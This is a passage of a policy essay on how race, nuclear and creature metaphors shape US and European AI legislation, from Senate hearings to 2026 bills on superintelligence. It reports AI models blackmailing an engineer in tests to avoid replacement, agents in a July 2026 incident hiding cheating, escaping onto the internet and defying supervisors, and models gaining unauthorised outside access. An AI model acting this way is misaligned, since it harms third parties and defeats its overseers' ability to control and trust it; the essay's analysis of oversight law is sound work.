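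In May, Hawley favored lawsuits, although the atom bomb comparison would suggest licensing. He distrusted agencies because he thought the companies they regulate usually capture them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. A right to sue is a normal remedy for a faulty product but an odd one for a bomb, because people can sue only after the harm is done. His office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023) also put elections and company liability in the headline. He backed licensing that September, in the framework he wrote with Blumenthal.

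### "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, said that America had to beat China and must choose between its own tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies". As evidence, he said that Congress had regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s, and that the American economy, about the same size as Europe's in 1993, had since become more than 50% larger. He credited technology and shale gas with nearly all of the difference. Comparing total output is weak evidence about regulation, because the gap also reflects exchange rates and America's faster population growth.

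Cruz then asked how harmful it would be "to winning the race" if America copied the EU with a heavy-handed process of prior approval. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Cruz had invited that answer by describing AI as a race and approval as a delay. He also misdescribed the EU's AI Act, under which developers mostly evaluate their own general-purpose models without waiting for official approval. Altman explained his answer by talking about training data, chips and popular products, and said little about safety tests.

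Altman had still moved a long way, since the licences he had asked for in 2023 are a form of prior approval. Lima-Strong called this a notable shift in posture. But when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, adding that he had become more afraid of rules that went too far as he "learned more about how the world works". He told another senator that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process, so he still supported checks on models, but voluntary ones.

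The senators' use of nuclear history changed as well. Graham had used nuclear power to argue for licences, but Senator Tim Sheehy used it to argue for speed and public support, listing nuclear energy and space as races that America had won because of a massive government effort. He did worry that a group with no state behind it might win the AI race and "wield more power than anyone else". But he mentioned loss of control only in a joke, saying he worried less about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, now that he knew the witnesses were in charge. Near the end, Senator John Fetterman asked about the "singularity", when AI might begin to improve itself very fast. Altman recommended "humility and some caution", and the committee moved on.

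Senator Andy Kim asked what exactly the race was, and speakers at the hearing described its goal differently. Brad Smith of Microsoft thought it was about worldwide adoption, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave emphasised infrastructure, and Altman wanted the whole world using American technology, from chips to applications. Schatz said the point was for American values to prevail, an idea Leach had also found in the earlier hearings. These goals call for different policies. If foreign customers decide the contest, for example, evidence that American models are safe might help win it.

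The two transcripts show that Altman's preferred metaphor and his preferred policy changed together, but not that one caused the other. Race language was already in use in 2023, when Cory Booker said "This thing is a race" and Altman himself named faster progress in China as one danger of a badly designed agency. By the later hearing, Republicans ran the Senate and the White House, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released impressive models, and OpenAI had more than 500 million weekly users and a vast building programme to protect. Any of these changes could have turned a company against licensing.

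### From the race to a ban on state laws

Cruz ended the hearing by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation of AI, or some other form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant, but liked the idea of a single light-touch federal approach. Cruz's model was a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access but left them free to protect people from harm online. He remembered it as a ten-year moratorium, though Congress had passed it for three years and then kept renewing it.

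Comparing AI development to a race makes state laws look like obstacles. Senator Cynthia Lummis said that America's lead over China had shrunk to about six months, and asked what a patchwork of state rules would do to that lead. Altman said a patchwork would be "quite bad", because a company could hardly work out how to comply with 50 sets of rules. Intrator feared building an expensive data centre in a state that later restricted its use.

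These complaints have some merit, but they don't depend on seeing AI development as a race. Marcus made a similar point in 2023, when he said that different rules in Missouri and California might force companies to train expensive models more than once. Wanting uniformity is a reason to have one set of rules, which could be strict, while the further claim that the rules should be light comes from the race metaphor.

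Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, and on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Cruz voted for removal. Many of the 99 wanted to beat China, but that was not enough to get the ban through.

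Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated the compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it and led the effort to remove the ban on state AI laws, saying that states had to be able to protect children and performers until Congress did. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 against copying artists' voices with AI. At the 2023 hearing, she had pressed Altman about a program that imitated Garth Brooks. She had also asked for federal preemption on privacy there, so she didn't object to preemption as such. But she wanted federal protection in place first, and she had constituents who would notice if it was missing.

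Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed to get the language into the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order describing a race with adversaries that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. The order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws.

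In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws for three years and put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In return, the leading developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In about a year, supporters of preemption had gone from asking for ten years to asking for three and offering audits in exchange, which suggests that the need to beat China was not a sufficient argument on its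 own.

In early December 2026, states were still free to legislate. California's SB 53 was in force, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress that month. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think a federal standard may follow. The preemption fight matters for misalignment because SB 53 explicitly covers models that evade their developers' control. If the 2025 ban had passed, it would probably have blocked that law, and Congress had nothing to replace it with.

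### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The case for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA rests largely on the idea that frontier AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on scarce inputs that governments can track. A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can account for by weight. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. The developer of a frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips, which very few factories can make. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, defends the comparison and proposes that governments track these chips much as they track nuclear material.

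A limit based on computing is difficult to maintain because the amount of computing needed for a given capability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer who needs 10,000 chips for a certain model today could match it with fewer than 300 in two years. Plutonium inspectors have a much steadier threshold. Altman told the senators in 2023 that a computing limit would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to base licensing on what a model could do, such as help create a new biological agent, though he admitted that this was harder.

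Inspectors also have to be able to detect violations. Uranium enrichment leaves traces that they can collect by wiping a surface, and seismometers register nuclear tests from thousands of miles away. A large data centre is hard to hide too, because it uses so much power, but nobody can tell from outside whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model during training, which inspectors could check against the developer's account of the training run.

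Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with enough preparation, checking an AI agreement need not be harder than the nuclear checks governments have already managed. But much of that preparation still had to be done, including developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing trade secrets. Nuclear inspectors have also made serious mistakes, such as missing much of Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 war.

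Nuclear technology and AI both have peaceful uses. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to nuclear power, and inspectors can usually tell civilian from military use. A typical power station uses uranium enriched to about 5%, while a weapon needs about 90%. No similar threshold separates AI models that help with vaccines from those that help with pathogens, and often the same model can do both.

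Durbin's point about government involvement also applies to licensing. After the Second World War, the US government had a monopoly on nuclear technology, which Congress loosened in 1954 by letting private companies run reactors under licence. Those licences allowed companies to enter a new business, whereas an AI agency would have to impose licences on companies that already sell their models to millions of people and have a strong reason to oppose licensing.

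The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on copying, because a model's weights, unlike a warhead, can be stolen without going missing, and the thief can then make any number of further copies. An AI inspector therefore has to act mostly before training or release, and has to care a great deal about computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as normal technology, doubt that governments could keep powerful models from spreading for long, since the necessary knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. If they are right, an agency could at most delay the spread while defences are built, though that delay may still be very valuable.

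The IAEA is also an imperfect model because it never limited the American or Soviet arsenals. Its inspectors mainly monitor countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. A more ambitious American proposal of 1946, the Baruch Plan, would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority, but the Soviet Union would not accept it while the United States kept its bombs. The two countries eventually limited their missiles through treaties with each other. Since the United States and China lead in AI, those treaties are probably a better precedent for AI than the IAEA.

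### Race talk and real rivalry

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, by making people feel insecure, discouraging careful discussion and perhaps starting a race that would not otherwise have happened. They thought an actual race would make conflict more likely and tempt developers to cut corners on safety, and that a victory might concentrate power in the winner's hands. They wanted researchers to present AI as a shared project instead.

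The Cold War offers an example of what they feared. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States built more missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the temptation to cut corners. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows it down. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance that this AI turns out well equals the winner's safety level.

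If two teams each know how able the other is, the result depends on the leader's advantage in ability and on the teams' enmity. Enmity is 1 if a team thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster, and 0 if it doesn't mind who succeeds. In equilibrium, the leader's safety level is its advantage divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

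The model gives some support to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, because disaster becomes more likely if talk of a race makes the teams more hostile. But it also supports people who want America to move faster, since a team with a bigger lead can take more precautions, though it has to give up some of that lead to do so. At the hearing in May 2025, everyone wanted to keep or extend America's lead, and nobody proposed using some of it to slow down.

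A senator could reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh that the rivalry is real, not just a metaphor. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and gentler American language would not have changed that goal. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, told the senators that "it is a race" and that American leadership was not guaranteed. A government that ignored the rivalry might come to depend on a rival's technology or face a better-armed enemy.

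That reply is right about the rivalry, but the word "race" implies a finish line and a single winner. Carmakers have competed for more than a century without either. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, though he still worried that militaries that feared each other would rush unsafe systems into use. His figures predate the current boom, but the distinction between a rivalry and a race is still useful, because one can take a rival seriously without believing that the first to arrive wins everything.

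Whether AI has something like a finish line probably depends on whether AI systems take over most AI research, as does the dispute between the oil view and the electricity view. If they do, the race comparison would be more accurate than its critics allow. But developers would also find it hardest to check what they were building in that case, so the comparison may be less accurate about what the winner would get.

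### Talks between the rivals in autumn 2026

Describing AI as a race does not rule out attempts at cooperation. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, yet in September 2026, after a summit with China, it announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

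Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

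These commitments are thin, and nobody can verify an unwritten promise. But they suggest that a government can talk of a race and still talk to its rival. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when they set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests while continuing to build missiles. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, while Washington was restricting China's access to chips.

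Talk of a race may make agreements rarer or weaker. Trump and Xi might have put more in writing without it, but one meeting is too little evidence to tell. Recent events, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July and the breaches that AI companies disclosed in September, probably mattered more than vocabulary. The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints. If either country lost control of a powerful system, it could harm both, whichever was ahead, so each has a selfish reason to care about the other's safety.

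An agency with inspectors is still a distant prospect, and nothing Trump or Xi announced in autumn 2026 would allow foreign inspectors into data centres. In June 2023, a month after Altman suggested an AI agency inspired by the IAEA to the Senate, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke in favour of one too. On 23 November 2026 he called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026).

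## AI as an agent, creature or species: from "electronic persons" to bills against superintelligence

A legislator who compares AI with an agent, creature or species can easily imagine a system that works against its owner, because these have aims of their own, unlike tools, oil, floods or missiles. Misalignment becomes the obvious danger, though the other comparisons mostly hide it. The agent, creature and species comparisons also suggest ideas about AI that nobody has shown to be true, such as a will to live or a claim to rights, and legislators have sometimes put more work into those ideas than into misalignment.

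### Estate agents, monsters and rival species

An agent acts for someone else but may have different aims. An estate agent who earns 1% of the price gains very little by waiting another month for a better offer, and so may urge the seller to accept the first one. An AI agent is misaligned in much the same way when it pursues something slightly different from the task its user gave it. The law already addresses this problem in human agents by limiting what they may sign, imposing a duty of loyalty, and usually holding whoever hired them liable for what they do on the job.

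American law has applied the word "agent" to software since 1999, when the drafters of a model statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, defined an "electronic agent" as a program that can begin or answer a transaction without anyone's review. Two such programs can make a binding contract that no one has read. In their comments, the drafters called the program a tool with "no independent volition of its own", whose user is responsible for the results. They also thought that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left that possibility to the courts. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) take a similar middle position. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues the goals people give it with some independence, but has no human-like intentions or moral responsibility.

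The word "agent" can still mislead. A human agent understands what the seller wants and fears losing a licence. We can't rely on software to do either, so the duties and penalties have to fall on the company behind it.

In the creature metaphor, AI is something that escapes its maker. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) combines that escape with a claim to rights and the fear of a rival species. Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature at once, and it turns to murder after people reject it. It asks Victor for a companion, which it says he owes it. He agrees, then destroys the half-finished mate for fear that the pair would produce "a race of devils".

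A legislator who thinks of Frankenstein will readily see that a company could lose control of what it built, but may also assume that AI wants to live, as animals do. Evolution gave animals that drive, but a language model need not have acquired anything similar. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a better reason to expect AI to resist being shut down, which is that a system with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it once switched off. A system capable enough to notice this will tend to prefer plans that keep it running, unless its training counteracts that tendency. It might resist being shut down without fearing anything, and might accept it once the task was finished. The difference matters for policy because engineers may be able to train a system to accept being switched off, whereas nobody could train an animal such as a tiger to accept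 being killed.

A species can displace its competitors without malice. Gorillas now depend on humans for their survival because the ancestors of humans became more intelligent than theirs, which Stuart Russell calls the "gorilla problem". The comparison explains why even an indifferent AI could be dangerous. It also suggests that AI systems would side with one another against humans. They might, but a company can also use one model to monitor another, and people have an influence over AI that gorillas never had over humans, because they train it.

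Freire and colleagues point out that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency (planning and acting) and experience (feeling pain or pleasure), and that agency does not imply experience. Misalignment requires only agency, while most arguments for giving AI rights depend on experience. Creatures usually have both, so people who compare AI to a creature or species can easily slip from discussing misalignment to discussing rights, or the reverse.

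### "Electronic persons" and the laws against them

The European Parliament came to the question of rights for robots while considering how to insure against the damage they cause. On 16 February 2017 it voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for civil-law rules on robots. The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and the robots of the playwright Karel Čapek, then turns to who should pay when a robot causes damage. One long-term option was to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

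A company is already a legal person that can own property and be sued, though nobody thinks it is conscious. Similarly, if a self-learning robot injured someone and no court could trace the fault to a designer or an owner, the robot, as an electronic person with its own insurance, could pay the victim. The resolution also said that for the time being a human, not a robot, had to be responsible.

But a robot has only the money that people give it. An electronic person could therefore work like a shell company, which limits what its owners can lose. Another option on the same list was to limit the liability of makers and owners who paid into a compensation fund. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission. They argued that legal personality modelled on natural persons would give robots human rights, that the company model assumes people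 direct the legal person, and that the proposal rested on "a robot perception distorted by Science-Fiction". The Commission never took up the idea. In 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

Loss of control was dropped as a concern early in this episode. Mady Delvaux, the member from Luxembourg who drafted the resolution, originally included a warning that AI might challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation and "ensure the survival of the species". The final text says only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Its opening line still mentions monsters, but the legislators argued about compensation.

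By contrast, some American states have ruled out personhood for AI in advance, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also exclude animals and natural features, in response to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and forests, and Utah's also excludes weather and astronomical objects. The laws have little to do with any theory of AI. Legislators seem to have included it because someone might someday claim that it is a person too.

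An Ohio bill introduced in September 2025 treats the idea of AI as a creature seriously. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient", forbid anyone to marry one, and stop them from owning property or serving as company directors. It would also keep responsibility for harm with owners, users and developers. A similar Missouri bill adds that a developer can't escape liability just by labelling a system "aligned".

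The rules on responsibility are useful, and they address the objection to electronic persons. But a legislature can't settle whether a system feels anything by passing a law, and denying a system legal rights does nothing to contain it. An agent with someone's password can empty their bank account even if the law bars it from owning one. The bans on personhood guard against the risk that people might believe too much about AI, but they are almost irrelevant to a system that ignores its instructions.

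### A film clip at the House China committee

On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened with a clip from the *Matrix* films in which the villain, a computer program called Agent Smith, has copied himself into an army. Krishnamoorthi described a "rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control. (In the films Smith has actually broken loose from the other machines.)

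Krishnamoorthi concluded that nobody should release artificial general intelligence, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe. He said he was working on a bill to require such systems to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. The second requirement treats the system as a sort of citizen. A court can fine or imprison a person who breaks the law, but it can't do that to a program, and the obvious alternative is to punish the developer. No one yet has a reliable way to show that a system shares human values, so a strict version of the first requirement might amount to a ban.

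Other members raised misalignment without mentioning the film. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic had given the model fictional emails showing that the engineer was having an affair and was about to replace the model with another system. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Jack Clark of Anthropic answered that companies run such tests to find and fix these problems. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, said that AI systems effectively write their own rules, and asked about systems that do AI research. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI might create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with.

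In a follow-up study that month, Anthropic found that models from several developers would use blackmail even when nobody threatened to replace them, if the plans of the company in the scenario conflicted with the goal they had been given. This makes the blackmail test weaker evidence of a survival instinct than it sounds, and closer to Omohundro's argument than to Shelley's novel. The scenarios were also artificial and gave the model few other ways to achieve its goal.

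Legislators at this hearing still discussed the race with China when they compared AI to a creature. Krishnamoorthi also showed pictures of Chinese robot dogs and urged Congress to keep Chinese AI models out of government. One witness, Mark Beall, tried to connect the two subjects by describing two races, an ordinary contest between countries and humanity's race against time to keep control of superintelligence. Dunn and Moran based their questions about control on test results rather than a film.

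### Frankenstein in September 2026

Fifteen months later, such incidents had actually happened. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, looking for the answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose warning alarmed Congress that September, left Anthropic on the 8th of that month.

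Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported a broader response than after earlier warnings, including from legislators who seldom say much about AI. Much of their language was about monsters. Hale (2026), in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, reported on 14 September that lawmakers wanted guardrails before the midterm elections. Four days later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned of a "monster on the loose", according to Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become ‘Monster on the Loose’* (2026). The headline of CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026), published the same day, described Vice President JD Vance as warning of "Frankenstein". At a Paris summit in 2025, Vance had said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Parra-Orlandoni et al.).

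In the Frankenstein line, the company is the doctor who raises the alarm. That fits September 2026 well, because the warnings came from people inside the laboratories. It also makes the maker both a credible witness and a culprit, so the comparison doesn't have to excuse anybody. Senator Chris Murphy blamed the companies more bluntly, without comparing AI to a creature, when he accused them of running a "blind race to build a death machine first", as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

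These speakers proposed measures much milder than their metaphors. Gallego wanted a bipartisan select committee on AI, according to Solender. Representative Ted Lieu, who spoke of "agents that go rogue", said that if people couldn't turn such systems off they might as well go to an island and "wait for the apocalypse", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Yet his bill with Moran and a separate Moran bill both resemble bank regulation. The "kill switch" in the joint bill could also mean just throttling or suspending a model, and Moran's own bill would have developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days.

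*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2026) shows where comparing AI to a creature helps and where it fails. The article describes incidents at two companies. OpenAI's models found a previously unknown vulnerability, got onto the internet, used exposed logins and went unchecked for four days, which is reasonably like an escape. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside companies, but the cage had been left open, because a contractor had given them an internet connection they should not have had. The article explains this difference, but a reader who remembers only the title will think that both companies need stronger cages, when one of them mainly needed to check its contractor's work.

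### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September, five days before Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the strictest proposal of the month, a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Sanders's office presented it as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

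The bill's ban on superintelligence has no time limit. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI below that level until a federal regulator was running and had set safety rules. It would direct the United States to seek international agreements to prevent others from building superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

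The first part is very broad. Current models already do better than most people at translation, programming and many exams, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers products on sale today. The second part is closer to what people fear, and it doesn't depend on the system's goals. A model able to help a general carry out a coup would count even if it did only what the general asked. The test therefore covers misuse and people seizing power, as well as misalignment, and a regulator could apply it without deciding whether a machine has a will of its own.

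The bill draws more on the metaphor of AI as a weapon than as a creature. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* attributes the comparison to Sanders's own office. The new department would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", much as governments have supervised the destruction of chemical weapons. In an August letter to the heads of three AI companies, Sanders had quoted the head of the CIA calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The bill's "corporate death penalty" applies to companies and presumably means forced dissolution, which is possible because a company, unlike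 an AI system, is a legal person.

The Hugging Face break-in probably explains the bill better than any metaphor does, since the announcement referred to it directly. Sanders also described the danger of AI in the same terms he had used to attack oligarchs for decades. The bill had limited support. Other Democrats preferred safety reviews or mandatory reports, and it will lapse with the current Congress in January 2027 unless it passes first. After the midterms, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This argument does not depend on seeing AI as a creature, since it would apply equally to a dangerous chemical.

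### Loss of control in statutory language

While Congress argued, state legislatures had already put loss of control into law, and they had done it without monsters. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of one of these kinds:

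- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The first of these is misuse, the third is loss of control, and the second could be either. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle such risks. The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally and that might evade its oversight. A law based on product sales can easily miss these models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

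New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, had a simpler test. It counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments, and the version that takes effect in January 2027 follows California's wording closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

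In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines loss of control at greater length. The term covers a system that acts against its instructions, changes its safety rules without permission, pursues goals its operators did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. The bill separately defines "scheming behavior", which covers a system deceiving the people who design or run it, for example by hiding what it can do. Developers would have to submit information to the Energy Department before deploying an advanced system, according to Blumenthal's office. While promoting the bill during the panic of September 2026, Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

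These laws do not seem to have needed the metaphor of AI as a creature, which is hard to find in them. SB 53 followed Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and a report by an expert group he had appointed, which recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reports. The legislators took their terms from the laboratories, where researchers were already testing whether models deceive their supervisors. Jay Obernolte also came to take catastrophic risks seriously without adopting the image of AI as a robot. *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (2023), an article reposted by AllSides, was written by the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI, evidently Obernolte. It mentions the "evil robots with red laser eyes" that people imagine but, as its title suggests, puts rules on data first. The preemption bill that Obernolte sponsored with Trahan in 2026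 would also make developers assess catastrophic risks.

The laws rely on comparing AI to an agent, because they describe models evading control and deceiving people, which a tool such as a chainsaw can't do. Under the clause about murder and theft, a court has to imagine a person in the model's place, much as it would have under SB 1047. Words like "deceive" and "scheming" may suggest more understanding than a model has, but an inspector can check them against its behaviour without deciding whether it meant to lie, for example by comparing what it reported to its supervisors with what it did.

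But technical wording can leave it unclear whether an incident must be reported, as the Hugging Face case shows. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in this case. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's agents hid what they were doing, but they were in a test, so lawyers could argue either way. New York's original wording would have covered the break-in more naturally. A legislator picturing an escaped monster would surely have wanted to hear about any escape, whether or not it injured anyone, so the image might have improved this part of the law, even though the rest did well without it.

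The senators' bill also shows that a sober definition can lead to a drastic power. It directs the Energy Department to consider how the government might manage superintelligence, including by nationalising it. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* says more strongly that Hawley wants developers to submit their models "for potential nationalization" before they may deploy them. A government that owned the only superintelligence would hold more power than any government in history, and neither the monster metaphor nor the technical definition draws attention to that risk.

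### A digital species and a fourth actor

The best-known version of the species comparison comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who was running Microsoft's consumer AI business when he suggested in an April 2024 talk that people think of AI as "something like a new digital species". He told the audience not to take this too literally. He said his purpose was partly cautious, because he thought people would contain AI better if they stopped regarding it as a mere tool. But he also predicted that these systems would become companions in everyone's lives. That is a kinder picture than one of humans as gorillas in a shrinking forest, and it better suits the commercial interests of Microsoft, which sells AI companions.

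By August 2025 Suleyman was warning, in the essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, that people would come to believe that AI systems were conscious and would campaign for their rights, even for citizenship. He asked companies not to design systems that seem conscious. The phrase "digital species" may have encouraged such beliefs, since people tend to think that a species has interests of its own and that wiping one out is wrong.

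*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, makes a more careful argument for comparing AI to a species. It points out that natural selection needs only variation, some way of passing traits on, and a difference in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because companies try many designs and copy the ones that do best. If the systems that spread fastest are those that gain influence and are hard to replace, selfish behaviour could become common without anyone planning it. The argument's weak point is that people do the selecting, at least for now, as breeders did when they turned wolves into spaniels. A law could change what companies select for. Comparing AI to a wild species hides the role of the few companies that decide which systems multiply.

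Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating advanced AI as a fourth actor in society because of its power, whether or not it can reproduce or feel. They argue that older technologies strengthened other actors, as the printing press amplified speech, whereas advanced AI wields power directly. They divide that power into five kinds: economic, epistemic (what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They would have several overlapping authorities check it, much as a federal constitution divides power among governments. Although the proposal is supposed to free policymakers from analogies, its title uses one, the "Digital Gorilla" in the corner of the room that nobody mentions.

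Comparing AI to states and companies has advantages over comparing it to monsters. Legislators know that an institution can be dangerous without being evil or alive, and legislatures have centuries of practice at limiting institutions. Unlike the image of a monster, the comparison also brings concentration of power to mind.

The proposal separates the AI from the company that owns it, which is the same problem as with the bank that lets a model approve loans. A regulator who charted the power of the AI and the company separately could underestimate the company. The fourth place makes sense only for a system that its company can no longer direct. Such a system really would be a new actor, but checks and balances might be of little use against it, because they work on institutions that obey court orders.

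### Whether the language excuses companies

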